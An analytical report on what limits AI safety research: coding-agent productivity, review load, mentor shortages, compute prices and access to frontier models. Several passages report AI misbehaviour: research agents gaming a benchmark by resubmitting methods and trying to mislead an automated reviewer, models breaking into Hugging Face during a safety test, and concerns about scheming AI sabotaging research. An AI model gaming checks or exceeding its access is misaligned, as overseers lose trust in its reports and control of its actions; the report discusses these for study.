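*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a recorded set of changes, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

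| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The total increase from these two and agents that work independently is 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. The figure for releases includes no separate effect for independent agents, which cannot make releases themselves.

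Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do part of the work at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means ρ = −3 in the production function given earlier. If both inputs have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of AI output would raise a stage's output by only 26 percent.

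Some of the extra code may be more lines doing the same job, and the study could judge quality only indirectly. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, which doesn't use AI, made about 23 percent more commits afterwards, so the timing of adoption could also explain some of the AI effect.

A safety group's closest equivalent to a release is a result other researchers can rely on. The stages that lead to such a result differ from those that lead to a release, so the 30 percent figure is not a forecast for safety research. But somebody still has to check an experiment before others build on it, and faster coding does not speed up the reading this requires.

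### Review

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues controlled for whatever affected everyone in a given month, their main estimate was 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average adoption effects of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as developers use AI more.

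The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Because the total had more than tripled, reviewers still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

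Developers undid changes no more often than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that it reveals little about hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. It should reassure a safety group less. Bugs in a product often surface when something stops working and a customer complains, but a bug in an experiment can produce a plausible number. If a script accidentally tests a model on examples from its training data, the method being tested will look excellent, and nobody will have a reason to undo the change.

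The closest evidence from AI research itself comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low in early 2024, so agents can't explain all of the difference from other contributors.

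Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

Even if each line is no harder to read, agents may write many more lines. Suppose one of the three-input group's original projects took 4 engineer-weeks, 3 for writing code and 1 for reading it. If agents do all the writing and produce the same amount of code, the project needs only 1 engineer-week. If they produce three times as much and people read all of it as carefully as before, reading takes 3 engineer-weeks, so the group saves 1 engineer-week instead of 3.

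This is a reason to count writing and reviewing as separate inputs. In a group whose reviewers are fully occupied, more code-writing has no marginal value, while another week of competent review could be very valuable. Groups can also use review more selectively. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes don't need a human reviewer. In research, a script that draws a chart may need only a glance, but somebody should read the code that computes the main result.

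AI systems can do part of the reviewing. Chen and colleagues relied on AI reviewers because their agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. A later automated search found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Others involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the detected cheating affected the reported methods. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count excludes any cheating it failed to recognise.

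### Large production codebases

Agents seem to help less in older code repositories. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in repositories dating from 2022 or later. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

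A small nonprofit may have hardly any old code. But a safety team at an AI company may have to make its methods work inside the systems that train and run commercial models, where a mistake can ruin an expensive training run. There is little public evidence about how well agents do this. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the agents wrote self-contained programs for models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

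In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, although the agent was trying to improve the model's score on that same audit. The trial also shows little about working with production code, because the agent was allowed to create training data but not to propose new training methods.

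Coding agents may also make shared code harder to work with later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of ordinary software projects, reports that after projects adopted agents, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18 percent and cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by about 39 percent. These increases persisted even where the gains in speed faded. If the same happens in safety groups, engineers who understand a group's whole codebase will become more valuable, even as the price of writing new code falls.

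### Which research will speed up first?

In January 2026, Jan Wehner forecast the order in which AI will make different kinds of AI research ten times faster. He expected most areas of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, to reach that speedup before most areas of safety research.

Wehner rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that are easier to speed up. The table gives his weights and the average ratings.

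| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour matters more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

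The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Building software around models so that they can act as agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The highest safety score was 5.93, for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. One capabilities area, better algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), scored below that, at 5.37, because such work needs so much compute.

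Much of this rests on Wehner's judgement, as he acknowledges. He spent about a week on the forecast and chose the weights himself. Each rating combines his own estimate with the average estimate from three AI models, in a ratio of 5 to 3. The calculation doesn't convert scores into a tenfold speed-up or a date. Some of the differences between scores are also small. Post-training methods, for example, scored 6.21, so slightly different ratings could have put them behind dangerous-capability evaluations.

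The result depends most on feedback. Without that factor, the two averages differ by less than 0.1, because safety research's lower need for compute almost offsets the other factors combined. Removing the risk of sabotage narrows the gap only from 1.24 to 0.94, and the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to close it.

A commenter on the forecast argued that feedback will get slower for capabilities research. Once models can do week-long tasks, testing whether a change has improved them may require week-long tasks, while researchers can still study many safety questions in minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues are more worried about safety research, because they expect some alignment failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. They think progress on these failures could be slower than progress in capabilities. Both concerns seem reasonable, and which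 matters more probably depends on the safety question.

Another commenter pointed out that some safety research can use large amounts of mediocre work. Someone testing a monitor for sabotage can learn from many examples of an attacker hiding a back door in code, even if an expert would spot every one. Wehner agreed but did not add this to his calculation, which also leaves out the people needed at various points in the research process. That second omission could matter a lot, given what happened to reviewers at He and colleagues' company.

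### Experiments that a machine can check

If feedback is the bottleneck in safety research, engineers can help ease it. Wehner recommends turning more safety problems into experiments with a score that researchers can try to raise. Chen and colleagues did this for ten failures, and their design shows roughly how much work it takes.

Each failure needed several benchmarks, because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't generalise. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden benchmark. Each method's description also had to be final before its result came in, so that an agent could not invent a justification afterwards.

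Other problems would be harder to set up. Suppose a group wants agents to find better ways of detecting hidden objectives in models. It could train 40 models, give half of them a hidden objective, hide from the agents which ones have it, and score each detection method by how many models it classifies correctly. Agents could then try hundreds of methods. But if the training left an obvious trace in the 20 altered models, the agents would find methods that detect the trace. Those methods would get excellent scores but be useless on a model that had acquired its objective in some other way. Someone who understands both the code and the safety question has to notice this flaw, preferably before the agents start.

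Some failures have no benchmark because they have only just appeared or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would build a realistic test from a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure. Someone would still have to discover the failure first.

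## Senior researchers, mentors and managers

It mostly takes a senior researcher to discover a new failure or notice that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. AI safety has few senior researchers and many people who want to learn from them, so organisations reject hundreds of applicants and still can't fill their posts.

A shortage of supervision can leave posts empty even while many applicants are rejected. Suppose an organisation has money for six new researchers, and its senior staff can spare a total of two days a week to supervise them. A beginner needs a day of supervision each week, and an experienced researcher needs a quarter of a day. The organisation could supervise six experienced people (1.5 days) but only two beginners, so it advertises for experienced people. Of its 400 applicants, 399 are beginners. It hires the one experienced applicant, which leaves 1.75 days, enough for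 one beginner. Four posts stay empty and 398 people are rejected, including some who would have done well with help. Higher pay might attract another experienced researcher, but quite possibly from another safety organisation.

### What employers told MATS

MATS Research runs a fellowship where newcomers do research under an experienced mentor. In the last quarter of 2025, it conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman, who did the interviews and wrote the report, describes it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose which organisations to interview. Fewer interviews concerned governance than technical research, so the findings about governance are less firm.

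The main finding is that organisations cannot absorb the junior researchers entering the field. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality drops, even where there is money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring people who can set their own research agenda and need very little supervision, usually people who are already senior. MATS calls this hyper-selectivity.

Scarce supervision also makes employers want strong evidence about a candidate, because a bad hire uses up time that supervisors don't have. They most trust having worked with the person themselves, or hearing from a colleague who has. According to MATS, this is better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references because professors praise all their students.

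Newcomers therefore need a senior researcher's time to earn the reference that would get them a job with a senior researcher. Fellowships offer a way round this problem. MATS has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some of its interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, and that employers run four-week work trials to screen four to five times as many candidates. These changes would help employers choose whom to hire, but they wouldn't increase the amount of supervision available.

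Some applicants are rejected for reasons other than a lack of supervision. A few larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but reached internal headcount limits. AI companies also fill most of their posts for putting safety methods into production with their own engineering staff, so outside applicants can be rejected even when there is plenty of supervision available.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

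MATS sorts researchers into three types, introduced in its May 2024 report *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* after 31 interviews. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. *Connectors* are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and can start new lines of research. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or communicating the work.

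| Type | Demand in spring 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterator | First choice of AI companies' safety teams and of organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Still strongly preferred, but organisations expect AI to take over more of the day-to-day experimental work |
| Connector | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most of the technical organisations expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
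| Amplifier | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

Employers wanted few Connectors in 2024, which is unsurprising because most small organisations form around one Connector's idea and then hire other people to pursue it. One reader compared asking existing organisations about their need for Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The field may need new research directions much more than its current employers do, and interviews with those employers would not reveal that difference.

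By late 2025, employers could imagine AI systems running many of the experiments, so a person with a good new question would need fewer Iterators to pursue it. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Its impression was that companies still wanted Iterators, but preferred those who were also something like Connectors, or at least had extreme research taste.

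The two reports do not establish a trend. The later one covers more governance roles, and much of what it reports about Connectors concerns expectations rather than actual hiring. In 2024, interviewees also disagreed about how needs would change.

The 2024 report began as an investigation of the common claim that a lack of research leadership is the field's main bottleneck. MATS found this "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It was mostly true of mid-sized organisations. Most smaller ones already had more ideas from their founders and advisers than they could pursue.

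### Splitting the supervisor's job

Supervision involves two kinds of work that can be split between people. One is judging which questions are promising, how large a project should be and whether a result means anything. People in the field call this ability *research taste*, and MATS describes it as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. The other is running meetings, keeping projects on schedule and dealing with staff problems, which a research manager can do without exceptional taste.

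Some employers in 2024 thought research vision and management skills tended not to go together. They had noticed that people with strong research vision were often less willing to compromise, so they looked for management skills first and left the vision to existing leaders. Google DeepMind has separate roles for managing people and leading research.

The gain from splitting the job can be large. Supervision originally limited the three-input group to six projects a quarter. If a research manager takes over two fifths of the supervisors' work, the group can complete 10, as many as its engineers can handle. This takes only four weeks of the manager's time each quarter. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the manager and the supervisors would have to keep each other informed.

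One contributor to the 2024 report estimated that a manager lets an organisation hire 5 to 10 more Iterators. He credited the manager with about half of the team's output, and so valued a manager at 2.5 to 5 employees. That value is too low if the organisation could not have hired those people otherwise, because hiring the manager then adds everything they produce, though it also adds all their salaries. Another commenter quoted Anthropic's interpretability team, which in April 2024 called managers its most important hiring need and expected management capacity to limit its growth.

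### More graduates than supervisors

The supply of beginners keeps growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, but many still take fewer fellows than they have room for.

The acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research. They make individual prospects look worse than they are, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten, each with a 3 percent acceptance rate, would have a 26 percent chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The true chance for most people is lower because programmes look for similar things, but still higher than 3 percent.

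Graduates who stay in the field will need supervision at work. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and according to the review, the rate for all fellowships is probably not much higher. At 80 percent, the class of 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 people. If each supervisor can take on five of them, they will need 320 to 400 supervisors with no other beginners to look after. Nobody seems to know how many supervisors there are. The review found no good estimate more recent than 2023 even for the total number of people in the field.

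Among senior research roles, the review identifies research manager as particularly hard to fill. It also reports a shortage of senior operations staff, such as heads of operations and chiefs of staff, without whom an organisation may be unable to grow. These jobs are for *generalists*, who run organisations and programmes instead of doing research. Many of these openings also attract hundreds of applicants, but almost no applicants meet the employer's expectations.

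Generalists are scarce mainly because employers want both long professional experience and commitment to AI safety, and most candidates have only one of these. A lack of supervision matters less. Employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers who already know it. People normally gain that knowledge through fellowships, most of which select for research skills.

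Some of these vacancies may result from employers' choices about pay and where to recruit. The review notes that technical posts typically pay better, and that leading an organisation often brings no more reward than research. Commenters objected to its claim that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit for a field, train newcomers and connect its organisations) outside AI safety. One pointed out that the environmental, labour and religious movements have done this kind of work for decades. Employers who haven't tried higher pay or looked in such places can't be sure that suitable people don't exist.

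The evidence is weakest for founders. The author's guess is that the field could use more of them, but the review found no solid evidence of a shortage. There may be enough potential founders and too few organisations to support them. (The review also describes a shortage of grantmakers, which belongs with the discussion of money.)

The author acknowledges having been around AI safety for only four months when the review was published. They also acknowledge that many of the sources were outdated or unreliable, that there was very little recent information about governance jobs, and that most sections rely heavily on material from MATS. The review's agreement with MATS about senior researchers is therefore mostly repetition and should not count as independent confirmation.

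### The argument that judgement is now scarce

If AI systems do the engineering, research taste could become the scarcest part of supervision. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives an unusually explicit version of this argument, written in March to guide his own team's strategy. It has five premises:

1. AI automates a research task sooner if the task is well specified and draws on few fields, if its results are cheap to check, and if there is fast feedback and plenty of training data.
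2. Carrying out a specified experiment has most of these features, so AI will do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months.
3. The team's research agendas are mostly stuck at an earlier step, which is turning a vague concern into a precise question.
4. AI will not substantially automate that step, or the choice of research directions, within 18 months.
5. As experiments become cheaper, choosing the right ones becomes more valuable.

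Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people to implement experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

Deceptive alignment illustrates the third premise. Roughly, it means that a model behaves well to hide its real aim. Before anybody can test for it, someone has to define it precisely enough to write the test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI system can offer 20 definitions, but a person still has to recognise which one captures the original worry. Africa expects AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at this.

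The first two premises fit the evidence on coding agents. The third rests on only five agendas from one team, which explicitly reported that it had not found the right questions for three of them. The third premise does fit what employers told MATS about needing people who can set agendas.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, and his evidence on choosing directions is mostly that nobody has claimed to have automated it. Eighteen months is also a long time for a forecast about AI. In March, when the best model solved 37.5 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, Africa tentatively expected theoretical work to resist automation longer than experiments. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored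 97.6 percent on a corrected version of that tier. Solving a stated problem is different from choosing one, but this rise is still a reason to be cautious about predicting what AI won't do by September 2027.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what limits the group. Suppose it has 20 ideas, two of which are good, and time to test four. Choosing well matters a great deal. If AI makes experiments so fast that the group can test all 20, choosing among them no longer matters. But if a supervisor needs a week to interpret each result, a group with six weeks of supervisor time can still handle only six ideas, and it needs to choose them carefully. Africa mentions the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine-learning research, which is true only if the results are easy to interpret.

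*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they test weaker models or look for indirect signs. Fuzzy tasks in safety research include deciding what those results imply about the powerful model, working out how much ten studies prove when they all share an assumption, and steering a whole body of research. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, expect people to do most of the important fuzzy tasks in the early stages of automation.

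They also think human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, even among senior scientists. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected that mistake, but a mistake about whether an AI system is safe to deploy might cause harm before anyone corrects it. Hiring more senior researchers would make judgement less scarce without making it reliable on these tasks.

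*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Some researchers and forecasters instead assume that only the limited capability of AI holds this research back, so they expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI systems are good enough to do it.

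This agrees with Africa that more capable models won't be enough, but it identifies a different shortage. An organisation can have excellent researchers and still lack a procedure for approving AI-written work, or permission to hire. The headcount limits that MATS heard about are a small example. If institutions are the problem, funding only people with good taste will leave some of them waiting for approvals.

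### Could models learn research taste?

Africa raises the main objection to his own argument, which is that taste may simply come from reasoning and search. What looks like a human's intuitive leap may be something a capable model can find by searching. If so, models could acquire taste quite suddenly.

*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to carry out every experiment, and three AI models judged the results.

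Of 415 proposals, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met that standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. This supports the view that taste improves with general capability. But the models were much less impressive at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first.

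About 44 percent of the ideas were also predictable, in that they appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written after reading only the paper. For one paper, the four larger models, each working once alone and once as a team, proposed the same experiment first in all eight attempts.

The study had no human researchers for comparison and limited each experiment to 45 minutes on one GPU, so it provides little evidence about choosing a research programme. Companies seem cautious about delegating that choice. Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

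In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how many features, such as the problem, motivation and proposed approach, the proposals shared with papers published in 2026, giving rarer matches more weight. On this measure, the 2026 papers matched one another only 11 to 14 percent of the time, and the agents' average score was about 18 percent of that baseline. The agents proposed the same topics as the papers fairly often, but seldom the same concrete approaches.

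Because an idea that nobody pursued could still be good, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper got the lowest ratings. However, the models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. People writing in 2026 could also react to that year's news and to one another's work, while the agents had no information from after 2025. Both probably make the gap look larger than it would be for the best models with the same information.

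Some parts of taste can be trained. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose benchmark results were known. After training on such pairs, models with 8 billion parameters predicted which idea would score higher more accurately than much larger frontier models did. Safety researchers could collect similar data, since the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' experiment all have scores. But Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

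No score measures whether a definition of deception captures what people were worried about. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, similarly argues that alignment may offer few tasks on which an AI system can learn safely from real outcomes. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes it as somewhat reassuring that companies have good commercial reasons to develop ways to check AI systems' work, because other industries need them too. It adds that these solutions might arrive too late for alignment.

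Models will therefore probably learn to predict benchmark results long before they can decide which safety questions matter. A supervisor who spends half the week predicting such results could soon have much more time to decide which questions matter.

### Why supervision grows slowly

Training new supervisors takes years. According to the 2024 MATS report, most people need years just to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. The research phase of MATS lasted 10 weeks at the time, so the programme depended on selecting applicants who already had most of those skills. Connectors are especially slow to train, because they develop their ideas through long discussions with experts, most of whom have very little time.

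Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each of whom trains four beginners for three years, and one beginner in eight becomes a mentor. After three years there are 50 new mentors, so the number of mentors has grown by about 14 percent a year. Now suppose that 10 mentors leave each year for jobs where they no longer train outsiders, and the remaining mentors take over their beginners. After three years, 70 of the original mentors remain and 50 new ones join them, for a total of 120, so growth falls to about 6 percent a year.

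AI companies are one likely destination for mentors who leave nonprofits, because both want the same people. In 2024 the companies' safety teams were most eager to hire experienced Iterators with strong machine-learning backgrounds, and by late 2025 employers across the field wanted researchers who could work independently. Neither MATS study counted how many people moved from nonprofits to companies. A nonprofit loses supervision when its only interpretability supervisor leaves, but the field as a whole may not, because that person may well supervise others at the company.

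Automation may also remove the jobs in which people learn to supervise. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economy-wide model in which AI takes over routine work and people therefore no longer gain the experience needed to check it. In the MATS interviews, organisations also expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They said that senior engineers get more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. However, the economic model is theoretical, and a beginner who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take might develop research taste faster than earlier beginners did.

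The same model suggests that supervisors may be helping to train AI systems that will replace them, because their corrections, code reviews and audit notes are good training data. Using that data could ease the shortage, but only for the kinds of judgement that supervisors write down and get right.

A person who joins a fellowship today is unlikely to be a capable supervisor by September 2027, when Africa's 18 months end. Training mentors from scratch is therefore a bet that human judgement will still be scarce in several years. That seems likely enough to justify some spending, but organisations can get help faster by hiring research managers to take over part of their supervisors' work and by recruiting experienced scientists from other fields. The 2024 report found that even an Iterator from outside AI safety can need six months or more of retraining, which is slow for an employer with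 an empty post but much faster than training a beginner.

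## Compute and access to frontier models

Compute is one of the easiest research inputs to buy, at least in small amounts. Anybody with a credit card can rent a GPU within minutes, while a supervisor takes years to train. However, people use "compute" to refer to three different needs, and the models that safety researchers most want to study are often not for sale.

### Three needs called compute

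Groups that train or modify models rent chips by the hour, and the rental can be cheap when the models are small. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on correcting bad behaviour, each method took about half an hour of training on one GPU, or roughly 800 GPU-hours for all 1,601 methods. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s, a common chip for this work, the training would cost about $2,200 at October 2026 prices.

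Groups that evaluate models mostly pay for *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A test in which a model works for days uses a great many. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each of their research agents $3,000 of model use over six days. With the same limit per run, an evaluation of 20 six-day tasks and five attempts at each would need 100 runs and could cost up to $300,000.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, has a budget of about this size. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, labelled "Compute budget". The grant would pay for 200 runs at $3,000 each, though Epoch may well spend some of it on other things.

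Research groups use tokens on agents that do research for them, as well as on agents they study. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $500 a day per agent, and at that rate one agent working all year would cost about $180,000. Agents can also cost far more than the experiments they run. Chen and colleagues had 50 agents working for up to 48 hours each, or at most 100 agent-days. At $500 a day, 100 agent-days would cost $50,000, more than 20 times the estimated cost of the training runs. The true cost was probably lower, since the agents that used the same model in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment spent less than half of their allowance.

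A group that says it needs compute should therefore say which kind, because a donated allocation of chips won't pay for tokens from Anthropic, and credit for Anthropic's models won't let anyone examine their weights.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Rental prices rose in 2026, although a chip normally loses value as it ages. By May, GPU-hours cost about 30 percent more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table combines three later sources. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures from the data firm Silicon Data. The list prices are from Nebius, which rents out AI chips, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The mid-October figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an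 Hour* (2026). The B200 chip is newer and faster than the H100.

| Price per GPU-hour in 2026 | H100 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon Data, January | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Silicon Data, August | close to $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| Nebius on demand, before 1 October | $3.85 | $7.15 |
| Nebius on demand, from 1 October | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Index of actual transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | – |
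| Median of 36 advertised prices, mid-October | $3.53 | – |

The transaction index is the best guide to what buyers pay on average. A small group that wants a few chips for a few weeks will probably pay closer to the advertised prices. The three-input group's 30,000 GPU-hours would have cost about $60,000 at January's price. They would cost $82,000 at the October index and $135,000 at Nebius's new list price.

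Price estimates are fairly consistent for the H100 but not for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing the data firm Ornn, put the year's price rise at 35 percent for the H100 and 120 percent for the B200. A 35 percent rise from just under $2 gives about $2.70, very close to the October index. But a 120 percent rise from just under $5 gives about $11, well above even Nebius's list price. Ornn must have started from a much lower price or tracked a different kind of contract, so a group budgeting for B200s should get its own quotes first.

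Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely causes of the rise. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an entire xAI data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, plus part of another. Safety groups therefore have to compete for chips with the much larger companies whose models they study. The three-input group's allocation would be enough to run about 14 H100s continuously, while Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

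Prices may well keep rising. Epoch AI found in a May 2026 analysis that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (*Our latest work*).

### Access that money may not buy

Anybody can pay to send questions to a released model, up to a limit set by the company. Companies usually don't sell access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, model weights or training data. A company that gives outside researchers access to any of these risks theft or the loss of commercial secrets, and its staff have to spend time supporting the researchers.

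In July 2026, some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often got a single connection to the model, shared with other testers, and quickly reached its usage limit. Cost was also a problem, because good security benchmarks needed more and more compute.

An evaluation with 500 tasks, five attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt uses 5 billion tokens. If the connection handles 1 million tokens a minute and four groups share it equally, each group gets 360 million tokens a day, and the evaluation takes about 14 days. A group with only five days can complete 36 percent of it, regardless of its budget.

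The group could try each task once instead of five times and finish in under three days. But if a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has only a 10 percent chance of revealing it, compared with 41 percent for five attempts. When testing periods are short, testers are therefore most likely to miss rare behaviour, which is often what safety tests are meant to find.

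More money would help with other parts of testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked the company to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly meant buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the test.

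Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks that short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from companies giving access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are checking. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, for example, is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens. Larger donations could replace the tokens but not the access.

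That dependence could affect what testers publish, even without threats from companies, because a tester who expects to need the next model has a reason to soften criticism. The Axios article doesn't show that this has happened, and it is based on a few interviews with people who would benefit from more access. But their complaints are specific, and companies could easily disprove them by publishing how much time and how many tokens each tester was given.

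Better access just before release might also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The week before he made this argument, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, outside testers need access to models that are still in training, which companies guard more closely than finished ones.

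### What open-weight models can replace

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anybody can download. Researchers can examine it, retrain it and run it as often as their chips allow, and other groups can repeat their experiments on the same model. Nobody can withdraw it or replace it with an update halfway through a project. Open models are therefore a good substitute for frontier models when researchers are developing interpretability methods, deliberately training a model to misbehave, or testing ways to catch the misbehavior. Chen and colleagues did their main experiment entirely on open models.

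Open models were also only four months behind the best closed ones, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. If that lag also holds for METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed one can. That would be good enough for most work on methods.

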